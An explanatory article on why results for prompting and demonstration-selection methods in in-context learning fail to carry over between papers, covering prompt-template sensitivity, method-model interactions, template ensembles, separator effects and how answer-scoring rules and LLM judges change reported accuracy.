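# Why comparisons of prompting and example-selection methods do not carry over from one paper to the next

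## How a prompting or example-selection method is tested

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. People can try to improve its performance on a task by training it further or by changing the prompt. One way to change the prompt is to add worked examples. The model then does the task from those examples without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training), which researchers call in-context learning. Each worked example is a demonstration, and the number of demonstrations is the shot count, k. A prompt with no demonstrations is "zero-shot", and one with several is "few-shot".

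Since about 2021, researchers have published many methods for wording prompts and choosing demonstrations, usually with a table in which the new method beats the old ones. Later comparisons often find smaller gains. Shu and Du (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, reran six selection algorithms on five datasets and found that some did not beat randomly drawn demonstrations on some tasks. These differences come from how the experiments are run.

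### One review under two templates

The field's favourite test task is sentiment classification: decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate it with two demonstrations, one for each label, and the one-word review "Amazing". Their prompt looks like this:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
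Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prompt stops where the answer should go. If the model gives "Positive" a higher probability than "Negative" as the next word, the experimenter records a positive verdict. Here is the same item in a wording that other researchers have used for the task:

```
Subpar acting. It was terrible. Beautiful film. It was great. Amazing. It was
```

The model now chooses between "great" and "terrible". The reviews, their labels and their order are the same, but the prompt template has changed. A template is the fixed wording, label words and separators that turn examples and a question into prompt text. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) divides it into four parts: the wording around the input, the wording around the label, the separator between the two, and the separator between one demonstration and the next. A human reader would barely notice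 a change to any of these parts, but it can shift a model's accuracy by more than a new method does, as the next section shows.

### An experiment from start to finish

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the most common selection method, tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3 on the 25,000 labelled test reviews of IMDB, a film-review dataset. The candidate pool, the labelled examples from which demonstrations are chosen, was the training set of a different collection, SST-2, with about 67,000 labelled excerpts. This imitated the situation of someone who has labels for a similar task but none for their own. The paper set k, the number of demonstrations, to 3 because more did not help, and used one template throughout.

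To apply the method, the experimenters used a smaller language model to turn every pool example and test review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then put the three pool examples with the closest embeddings in each review's prompt. GPT-3 continued each prompt, and its answers matched the correct labels for 91.99% of the reviews.

That figure means little without a baseline. Liu and colleagues also drew demonstrations at random five times, which gave an average of 87.95% with a standard deviation of 2.74 points. Any selection method has to beat this random baseline. A second baseline left out GPT-3 and took a majority vote among the labels of the three neighbours. It scored 50.20%, no better than chance, so the retrieved labels alone do not explain the method's result.

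The gain was therefore about four points, but it depended on one of the method's settings, the embedding model. Accuracy was 90.20% with a model that had extra training on sentence-comparison tasks and 93.43% with one trained further on SST-2, so the gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 5.5 points.

Most papers then repeat the procedure on several datasets and average the results. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, did so with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and 200 test items from each of six datasets. Retrieving five similar demonstrations from a pool of 300 had the highest average, 78.33%, against 77.83% for a fixed list of 200 demonstrations and 74.50% for zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting nonetheless scored highest on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Retrieval's overall lead also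 depends on one dataset, because without the arithmetic questions the fixed list averages higher on the published figures, 81.3% to 80.8%. The gap between the best and second-best configurations was not statistically significant on any dataset tested.

### The families of methods

Liu and colleagues' procedure, now usually called TopK, selects examples by similarity. Some versions count shared words instead of comparing embeddings.

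Its weakness is redundancy. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, give the case of a model that must turn a request into calendar code: add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. The nearest pool examples are two paraphrases of a plain meeting with Jim, and neither demonstrates how to look up a manager. Their remedy is to choose demonstrations as a set. If c(s, z) measures how well demonstration z matches aspect s of the test input, the set Z scores

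coverage(Z) = Σₛ max_{z in Z} c(s, z)

so each aspect counts once, through whichever demonstration matches it best, and a second paraphrase adds almost nothing. The rule brings in a less similar request about Doug and his boss, which contains the missing step. Diversity methods pursue the same end more bluntly, for instance by marking a candidate down for resembling one already in the prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, reviewed the studies that weigh similarity against diversity and concluded that the right balance depends on the task and dataset.

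Other researchers select demonstrations by difficulty. *PaRaDe* (2023), a study of ranking search results, picks the hardest ones, meaning those where the model assigns the search query the lowest probability given the matching document. *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) splits the pool into difficulty levels, using information such as school grade, and takes one demonstration from each.

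A trained retriever learns which demonstrations help instead of following a hand-made rule. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) fetched 50 candidate demonstrations for each training example and used a language model to measure how probable the correct output was with each candidate in the prompt. They labelled the top five candidates as good and the bottom five as bad, then trained a small search model on those labels. The search model can then find demonstrations for a new input without calling the language model.

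After the demonstrations are chosen, they still have to be ordered, and four demonstrations allow 24 orders. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that bad orders tend to push nearly every prediction onto one label. One of its rules for choosing an order therefore has the model write unlabelled test inputs, tries every order on them, and keeps the order whose predictions are spread most evenly over the labels.

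Other methods keep the demonstrations the same and change how the experimenter gets a label from the model's probabilities. Direct prediction, as in the example above, uses the probability of each label given the review. Channel prediction, which Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) brought to prompting in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, uses the probability of the review given each label. Calibration corrects for the model's bias towards one answer. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review in their prompt with "N/A", which ought to make both labels equally likely, but the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They correct for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability in the "N/A" prompt. A review that scored 60% positive would then score 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the predicted label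 would change from positive to negative.

Two families of methods concern the rest of the prompt. Instruction optimisation searches automatically for better wording of the task description. In Krazius and colleagues' version, the program runs the current prompt on labelled examples, shows a language model the mistakes, has it write revised prompts and keeps whichever prompt does best on a second batch of examples. It repeats this for up to three rounds. Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps between question and answer, so that the model works through the problem before answering.

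### What a results table measures

Each row of a results table bears the name of a method. The number in the row comes from that method together with the model, dataset, pool, shot count, template, random draw and scoring rule that the experimenters happened to use. Write c for all of these other choices and S(A, c) for the score of method A under them. One paper reports S(A, c₁), another reports S(B, c₂), and a reader subtracts:

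S(A, c₁) − S(B, c₂) = [S(A, c₁) − S(B, c₁)] + [S(B, c₁) − S(B, c₂)]

The first bracket is the advantage of A over B with everything else equal, which is what the reader wants to know. The second bracket is the change in B's score from one set-up to the other. It does not depend on A, and neither paper reports it.

Careful researchers rerun the older method in their own set-up, so both methods are tested under the same conditions, but the result may still not hold in other set-ups. Min and colleagues, for instance, compared channel prediction with a direct method that already had a calibration-style correction. They used the same four wordings for both, and the best channel variant led the best direct one by 3.1 points on average. Voronov and colleagues later found that the templates in that paper did not overlap with those in Zhao and colleagues' calibration paper. They suggest that the lead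 of channel over calibration may reflect wordings that suit the channel method. The lack of overlap does not prove this, but nobody could rule it out from the published tables.

Rerunning the methods is also difficult. In Shu and Du's comparison, three of the seven entries shared inference code from one research project, and a fourth restricted the model to a list of permitted answers, so some of the differences in scores come from the code rather than the methods.

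When the size or sign of a method's advantage depends on the dataset, model or template, statisticians speak of an interaction. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Accuracy (%), invented | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 70 |
| Method B | 74 | 75 |

Method A beats method B by 6 points on Model 1 and loses to it by 5 on Model 2. Two papers that each tested only one of these models could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both experiments were sound. Averaged over the two models, A leads by half a point, which is far from the result on either one.

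Interactions between method and model are usually less clear-cut than a full reversal. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared TopK with MDL, which searches among similar examples for the subset and order that let the model encode the labels most compactly. Averaged over five datasets, MDL beat TopK by 4.9 points on the small, older GPT-2. TopK was ahead on three newer models, but by at most 0.6 points, which is too little to call a reversal. MDL's clear advantage had roughly disappeared on the newer models, and a reader who saw only the GPT-2 results could not have predicted this.

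When more than two methods are compared, rank correlation can summarize in one number how far two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose five templates finish in the order P, Q, R, S, T on one model and Q, R, P, T, S on another. P has moved by two places and each of the others by one. Spearman's rho uses the sum of the squared shifts, 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and equals 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24) = 0.6. Kendall's tau is based on pairs. Of the ten pairs, seven keep their order and three swap, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

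Even with a rho of 0.6, the best template on the first model came third on the second. Rho can also be high merely because the same templates do badly on both models, so Voronov and colleagues preferred to count how many of the ten best templates two models share. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders of four demonstrations on two sizes of GPT-3 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.05, so the best order for the smaller model was almost no guide to the best order for the larger one.

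All of this also applies to measuring models. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Better elicitation raises a model's score without changing the model. On Krazius and colleagues' arithmetic questions, GPT-4o-mini scored from 51.5% to 66.0% depending on the prompting technique and the number of examples available to it, so an evaluator who tried only the weakest configuration would have underrated the model by more than 14 points. The subtraction problem also affects comparisons between models. If two developers each test their own model with their own prompt, A and B in the equation stand for models instead of methods, and the second bracket appears again.

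## How the prompt template changes which method wins

Researchers who introduce a way of choosing demonstrations usually report scores under one template and do not explain why they picked it. To test how such comparisons change when the template varies, Voronov and colleagues ran several published methods on the same randomly drawn templates. This kept a method from leading because one template's wording happened to suit it.

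### Four parts, 216 templates

They built every template from short lists of options for its four parts. For SST-2, the film-review dataset, the lists were these:

| Part of the template | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wording around the input | "input: …", "text: …", "sentence: …", or the bare text | 4 |
| Wording around the label | "output: …", "target: …", "label: …", "emotion: …", "sentiment: …", "A … one.", "It was ….", "All in all ….", "A … piece." | 9 |
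| Separator between input and label | space, new line | 2 |
| Separator between demonstrations | space, new line, blank line | 3 |

Any combination is a valid template, so there are 4 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 216. The other three datasets are DBPedia (encyclopedia entries, sorted into 14 classes), AG News (news items, sorted by topic) and TREC (questions, sorted by the kind of answer they call for). Each has seven label wordings, such as "Topic: …" and "It is about …", which gives 4 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 168 templates.

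The researchers tried to remove the bad options from the lists but found none they could safely drop. "It was …" was the best label wording for Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and one of the worst for Falcon 40B, a comparable open model. Falcon 40B's best template used "sentiment: …", which on average was among its worst label wordings. The parts of a template interact, so a researcher cannot build a good one by scoring each part separately and combining the best.

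### Selection methods under random templates

The study covered 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nineteen were base models, trained only to continue text, and two were instruction-tuned, trained further to follow requests. For each combination of model, dataset and method, the researchers drew demonstrations three times and tested each draw with ten random templates, for 30 runs. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy across those runs reached 35% of the mean.

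Falcon 7B, given two random demonstrations, averaged 77% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 16 points across templates and draws of demonstrations. If two papers tested the same method on this model, each with its own template and demonstrations, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of 16 × √2, or about 23 points. This overstates the gap between real papers, because a careful researcher would not pick a template at random from a mix-and-match list. But papers on example selection mostly report gains of a few points, so the gap would have to be much smaller to fall below them.

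The researchers then tested two published selection methods against random demonstrations, with four demonstrations in each prompt. ITM (for "implicit topic model") trains a small model to represent the concept behind a task and selects the examples that best predict that concept. z-ICL works without labelled data: it retrieves unlabelled sentences similar to the test input and attaches random labels to them. The results for Falcon 7B, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

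| Accuracy (%), Falcon 7B | Random | ITM | z-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83 (16) | 82 (16) | 68 (11) |
| DBPedia | 49 (18) | 58 (9) | 27 (9) |
| AG News | 60 (19) | 63 (15) | 52 (12) |
| TREC | 39 (11) | 29 (9) | 25 (8) |

The pattern was similar across the base models. ITM had the highest average for every model on AG News and for 80% of them on DBPedia. Random choice had the highest average for 75% of them on SST-2 and for all of them on TREC. z-ICL never came first on any dataset.

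The comparison is unfair to z-ICL. The random baseline draws examples with their correct labels, while z-ICL uses no labels and so solves a harder problem. ITM was also at some disadvantage. Training its concept model takes about 30 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so Voronov and colleagues trained none for the larger models. Instead, they reused the demonstrations selected by the original GPT-2 concept model, relying on the ITM paper's observation that such choices carry over between models. Even so, ITM beat random choice on some datasets and lost to it on others. For the two instruction-tuned models, both newer than the rest, ITM and random choice scored within a point of each other on SST-2 and DBPedia.

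The ranking of methods for reading a label off the model's probabilities also changed from dataset to dataset. Calibration most often had the highest mean on DBPedia (in 82.5% of the settings), AG News and TREC, while direct prediction, the plain method, did so on SST-2. Channel prediction usually varied least from template to template, except on TREC. An experimenter who wants the highest average would therefore choose a different method from one who wants the least variation across templates.

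### The templates in the original papers

In an appendix, Voronov and colleagues list the templates from the papers that introduced these methods. For SST-2, the ITM paper used a single template, with "sentence:" before the review and only the word "negative" or "positive" after it. The z-ICL paper also used one, with "Review:" and "Sentiment:" and the labels "terrible" and "great". The channel paper used four templates and the calibration paper used fourteen, including one in which a friend asks whether the film deserves 0 or 5 stars. No two of the four papers share a template, although the papers refer to each other.

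On DBPedia, even the answers the model had to predict differ between the two papers. The channel paper used labels such as "Educational Institution" and "Office Holder", while the calibration paper used "School" and "Politician". A short, common word may be easier for a model to predict than a long, official one, regardless of the merits of either method.

The researchers also tried to reproduce ITM and z-ICL with the templates and channel prediction used in the original papers, then repeated the runs with ten random templates. On SST-2, z-ICL with the model GPT-J reached 86% accuracy with the original template but averaged 61% with the random ones. Changing only the template lowered accuracy by 25 points, which fits their suspicion that published gains are partly due to a lucky choice of format. On GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the loss was only three points.

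ITM, by contrast, scored higher on average with random templates than with its original paper's template in eight of ten cases, covering five models on two datasets. For LLaMA-7B on DBPedia, the score rose from 68% to 80%. The original template was evidently not an unusually good one for these models. The appendix has no random-demonstration baseline in the same set-up, so its results don't establish how much of ITM's gain remains when the template changes.

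In the largest discrepancy, the ITM paper reports 17% for LLaMA-7B on DBPedia, while Voronov and colleagues got 68% with the same template. They suspect the cause was the original code, which prepared the text in a way specific to the GPT family's tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) and so put other models at a disadvantage.

A defender of the selection methods can object that a template is part of its method, so testing ITM with other people's wording does not test the method as proposed. Voronov and colleagues reply that the best template changes with the model and even with the number of demonstrations. Treating the template as part of the method would therefore require a new template search for every set-up, and authors often don't report how they chose theirs. This reply depends on whether good templates fail to carry over between set-ups, which the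 researchers tested separately.

### Whether a good template stays good

They took 30 random templates, scored all of them in two set-ups, and kept the ten best from each. The tenth-best template still reached about 90% of the best one's accuracy, on average, so they counted any template in both top tens as a successful transfer. (On DBPedia and TREC the scores fell off faster.) To measure the overlap they used intersection over union: the number of templates in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share m templates, this is

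IoU = m / (20 − m)

which runs from 0 for no shared templates to 1 for identical lists.

Two lists of ten templates drawn at random from the same 30 will also share 10 × 10/30 = 3.3 templates on average, because each template on one list has a 10 in 30 chance of being on the other. That is 3.3 shared templates out of 16.7 distinct ones, an overlap of about 0.2. Any reported overlap has to be compared with this chance level.

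Voronov and colleagues compared direct, channel and calibrated prediction in pairs, keeping the model and demonstrations the same. They measured how much the ten best templates for each method overlapped and averaged the results over the 19 base models. The overlaps ranged from 0.23 for one pair on TREC to 0.54 for one pair on DBPedia. An overlap of 0.23 corresponds to 3.7 shared templates out of ten, hardly more than chance. An overlap of 0.54 corresponds to seven, which is real agreement, though three of one method's ten best templates are still not among the other's. Most of the averages are nearer the lower end. Between channel and calibration, they were 0.31 on SST-2, 0.45 on DBPedia, 0.35 on AG News and 0.28 on TREC.

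The overlap in best-performing templates exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models, even within a family of models with the same design and training data. Adding demonstrations, or selecting them differently, also changed which templates performed best. So a researcher who tunes a template for one method and reuses it for the baselines probably puts the baselines at an unintended disadvantage.

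When many templates score almost the same, small differences decide which of them make the top ten, so the overlap is low even though swapping one for another would barely change the score. The overlap shows whether the winners change, but not how many points a user loses by keeping the old winner.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, analysed four models and found that one template is rarely the best or the worst for every example in a dataset. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and for over 70% on two of the tasks. A template that wins on a dataset therefore often does so by gaining more examples than it loses, and a different sample of examples may produce a different winner.

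### Averaging over templates

Voronov and colleagues recommend that researchers either aggregate results over several templates or evaluate each method in its own best template. For people who want one answer per input, they propose template ensembles. The experimenter runs the model on the same test input and demonstrations in N different templates, averages each label's probability over the N runs, and picks the label with the highest average. The researchers also tried a majority vote among the N answers, but it did badly on tasks with many classes. Accuracy stopped improving at about four or five templates.

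On SST-2 with two demonstrations, five templates made a large difference (standard deviations in brackets):

| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Channel | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, one template | 83 (14) | 83 (8) | 88 (13) |
| Llama 2 70B, five averaged | 95 (1) | 92 (1) | 94 (3) |
| Falcon 40B, one template | 79 (17) | 81 (9) | 87 (13) |
| Falcon 40B, five averaged | 93 (1) | 91 (1) | 95 (0) |

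The ensemble also changes the order of the methods. On Llama 2 70B, calibration beats direct prediction by five points with a single template, but direct prediction leads by one point with five templates. On Falcon 40B, the ensemble moves direct prediction ahead of channel prediction. Much of the more elaborate methods' advantage here seems to have come from protection against bad templates, which averaging also gives direct prediction.

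Averaging predictions over several templates does not always help. On TREC, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B with direct prediction rose only from 41% to 42%, while its standard deviation rose from 7 to 9 points. Small ensembles can also lose accuracy if one of their templates is poor. Each added template requires another full run of the model on every test input, so five templates take five times as much computation as one. The method as described also needs a fixed set of labels whose probabilities can be averaged, so it does not apply to tasks such as writing essays or computer programs.

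Averaging over prompts also leaves the model itself unchanged, and Sadrieh points out that the sensitivity returns as soon as the user goes back to a single prompt. Sadrieh tried to remove it in training instead. When a model was trained on several phrasings of the same task, different phrasings pushed 57% of the trained parameters in opposite directions. Two procedures that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the per-example variance of fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. They may help future models, but they can't correct published comparisons between methods.

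Another solution is a common standard. Cho and Inoue (2025), in *StaICC*, attribute the inconsistent results in the literature on in-context classification to differences in templates, instructions and data sampling, and offer a standardised toolkit. If everyone uses it, scores from different papers become comparable. But if the standard is a single template, the transfer results suggest that it will favour the methods and models that happen to suit it, and every paper will share that bias.

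### Newer models and other tasks

The evidence from Voronov and colleagues is old for this field. Their newest models date from 2024, and most are older. They tested only two selection methods, neither of them TopK, on four classification datasets, and they did not vary the label words. Other studies address whether format still matters for current models, but most of them compare models instead of selection methods.

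This line of work goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which used a small grammar to generate prompt formats with the same meaning, varying only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the way options were numbered. The study kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and tested 10 random formats on each of 53 tasks. The accuracy gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 points and a maximum of 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, dropping the colon after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The effects of small changes were hard to predict. When the researchers changed a format twice in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores came in random order.

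Changing the prompt format can also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% probability that the trailing model led by at least two points under another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant at the 5% level. A significance test on one format therefore doesn't guard against such reversals, because it accounts for random variation in the test items but not for the choice of format.

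The gap between the best and worst formats should be interpreted with care because it can only grow as more formats are tested. One estimate is that doubling the number of formats from 10 to 20 would widen it by five points or more on about 17% of tasks. The gap also depends on how answers are scored, and was larger with text matching than with comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

The separator between demonstrations, one of the four parts in Voronov and colleagues' scheme, matters a good deal by itself. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols in that position in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 34% to 52%, Qwen2.5-7B from 42% to 65%, and Gemma-2-9B from 31% to 60%. They could put any of the models they compared in first place by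 choosing the separator. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@".

Few people would separate examples with question marks, and the standard deviation across the 30 separator symbols was a smaller 4 to 6 points for the open models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the gap between the best and worst separators was only 2 to 10 points. Adding a line that named the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU by 14.2 points, so some of the damage came from models failing to find where one example ended and the next began.

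On this evidence, adding demonstrations does not reliably reduce the template's influence. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this influence fades exponentially as demonstrations are added, because the examples themselves identify the task. This fits the results for Falcon 40B, whose standard deviation on SST-2 fell from 17 points with two demonstrations to 7 with four, but Falcon 7B's stayed at 16. When Su and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations from two to ten on a task of sorting bank customers' queries, switching the separator between a space and a new line could still move Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy between 20% and 80%. A bad separator may be a special case, because it makes the examples themselves harder to read, and the proof relies on the model learning from them.

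*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It modified the prompts of eight common benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The modifications were typos and split words, extra characters around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. A single modification changed the ranking of six open-weight Llama and Qwen models in 63% of cases.

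That percentage counts any change of order, including a swap between two models that were nearly level. Rank correlations better show how large the changes were. When the prompt had no demonstrations, spaces around punctuation or split words left a Spearman correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original order. These are small changes, since one swap between neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Quotation marks or new lines around the prompt lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, which is what results when one model moves past three others. With demonstrations, the order was steadier, with a correlation of 0.73 for the same padding. These alterations are mechanical, closer to a change of separator than to a rewording, and paraphrases had far smaller effects on most of the models.

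The worst typo-like change also lowered commercial models' average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy but only cut the average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Each prompt ran only once, so an unknown part of the variation comes from randomness in the models' outputs.

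Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five datasets of multiple-choice questions about images. They varied the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the mark between a label and its text, and the separator between options, for 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats, and controlled for the order of the options. On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge dataset, the model LLaVA-OV ranked second-to-last with one format and first with another, with an accuracy difference of nearly 50 points.

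Much of the variation between prompt formats has been traced to the tokenizer. Some models' tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain "A" the model must answer with never appears as a token in the prompt. With formats that have this problem, LLaVA-1.5 scored 43 points lower on average and LLaVA-OV 31 points lower. Qwen2.5-VL's score did not drop, and Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, varied least across formats. An evaluator can check for this problem before running any tests.

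Rosenthal and colleagues also measured how many points models gain or lose when a format is carried over from one dataset to another, which the overlap statistic leaves out. For each model, they found the best format on one small dataset, V*Bench, and used it on the other four. On A-OKVQA this beat the dataset's standard format by 21.6 points on average, but almost all of that came from three models that gained between 41 and 60 points by avoiding a format that worked very badly for them. The other four models changed by between −0.7 and +2.3 points. On the remaining three datasets, the average change was under half a point either way.

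GPT-5.2-mini beat the smaller GPT-5.2-nano on V*Bench under all 48 prompt formats, averaging 70% against 60%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged only three points more than the 7-billion-parameter version, and the smaller model won under 7 of the 48 formats. Differences between example-selection methods are more often about three points than ten, so a change of format could also reverse their ranking.

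## How answers are scored, and how much apparent sensitivity that creates

A template can lower a model's score without making its answers worse. If a new wording leads the model to write "oxide" where the marking program accepts only "D", the program records an error. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way, and that a language model should do the marking instead. Since then, other researchers have found that models used as markers are sensitive to the wording of their own prompts.

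### Three ways to mark one reply

*Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates multiple-choice testing with a question about the form in which silicon most often occurs in nature. The options are A (metallic element), B (sulfide), C (fluoride) and D (oxide), and the prompt ends with "Answer:". Suppose a model replied, "A compound with oxygen, so the answer is oxide." A human marker would accept this.

One common method compares the probabilities of the answer options, as in the film-review example but with the letters A to D as the labels. The model never writes its reply. Here the model is about to begin a sentence with the article "A", so the program records option A, "metallic element", and marks it wrong. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this first-token misinterpretation. A related error occurs when the model would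 begin with a word such as "I", because the program must then choose among four letters that the model was unlikely to write.

Another method lets the model write its reply and searches the text for a pattern, such as "answer is" followed by a letter from A to D. Here the program finds "answer is oxide", which has no option letter, so it records no answer and marks the question wrong. Both methods are heuristic scoring, meaning they follow a fixed rule.

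An LLM judge is a second language model that is given the question and the reference answer and decides whether the reply matches. A competent judge would see that "oxide" is option D and mark the reply correct. The same reply has now been recorded as A, as no answer, and as D.

Each method also involves smaller choices that papers rarely mention. With option probabilities, one is whether to attach the space after "Answer:" to the answer letter. In many models "D" and " D" are different tokens, and researchers disagree about which to use. *Mind the Gap* compared them on 15 models. On MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space attached. No model's MMLU score moved by more than 2.5 points, but on another dataset, HellaSwag, Qwen's accuracy rose by more than 11 points.

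Text extraction can move scores much further. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied several extraction rules to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Accuracy (%) by extraction rule | 32B | 14B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase, such as "answer is X" | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
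| Option letter in brackets | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
| Many phrasings of "the answer is X" | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| The testing toolkit's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |

Each of the three models comes first under at least one rule. The table somewhat overstates the problem, because Jo and colleagues wrote most of the rules for the original MMLU, which has four options per question, while the number of options in MMLU-Pro varies. The rule that requests a format also changes the prompt, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of extraction. Still, the two most successful rules differ by 3.7 points on the 32B model and by 0.4 on the 8B model.

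Their remedy is to call the model again with the question, its own reasoning and the word "Answer:", then read the short reply. This raised the three scores to 77.0%, 72.6% and 72.0%. Jo and colleagues labelled 300 replies on which the two approaches disagreed, and the second call matched the human reading far more often than the extraction rules did. They also note with approval that the second call ranked the three models in order of size on the original MMLU, but this is weak evidence, because confirming the expected ranking is not a good reason to trust a scoring method.

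### Changing the scorer and keeping the templates

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the variation between templates comes from the scorer. They ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) are multiple-choice. The other three are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

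For each benchmark, GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into 12 templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers marked the options, and in how they asked for the answer. The researchers scored the models' answers with a fixed rule and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. They measured the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over the 12 templates, and the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of templates.

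On ARC-Challenge the fixed rule compared option probabilities, and Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so under some templates the probability rule gave scores near chance to a model that could answer most of the questions.

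The rankings also became steadier. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rule | Rank correlation, judge, same models | Rank correlation, judge, all seven | Questions with one human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
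| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The fixed rule did as well as the judge on MATH. The rule takes the final answer from a marked box, simplifies the expression and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the reference answer. A good rule can therefore replace the judge where a program can check the answer.

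For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a much older model, the judge also cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so newer models do not explain the improvement either.

### How far the result reaches

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed both the scoring method and what was scored. The probability rule compares the probabilities of the answer letters before the model writes anything, while the judge marks a finished reply. One template asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows it begins with "I", and the probabilities of the letters at that point mean little. Letting the model write may have been enough to remove much of the variation. Testing this would require applying a careful extraction rule to the same written replies, which the study did not do for multiple choice.

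The open-ended benchmarks come closer to isolating the effect of the scoring method, because the rule and the judge both score written text. Using the judge made no difference on MATH. It did on NarrativeQA, but the rule there counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks against a reference answer of "50 years".

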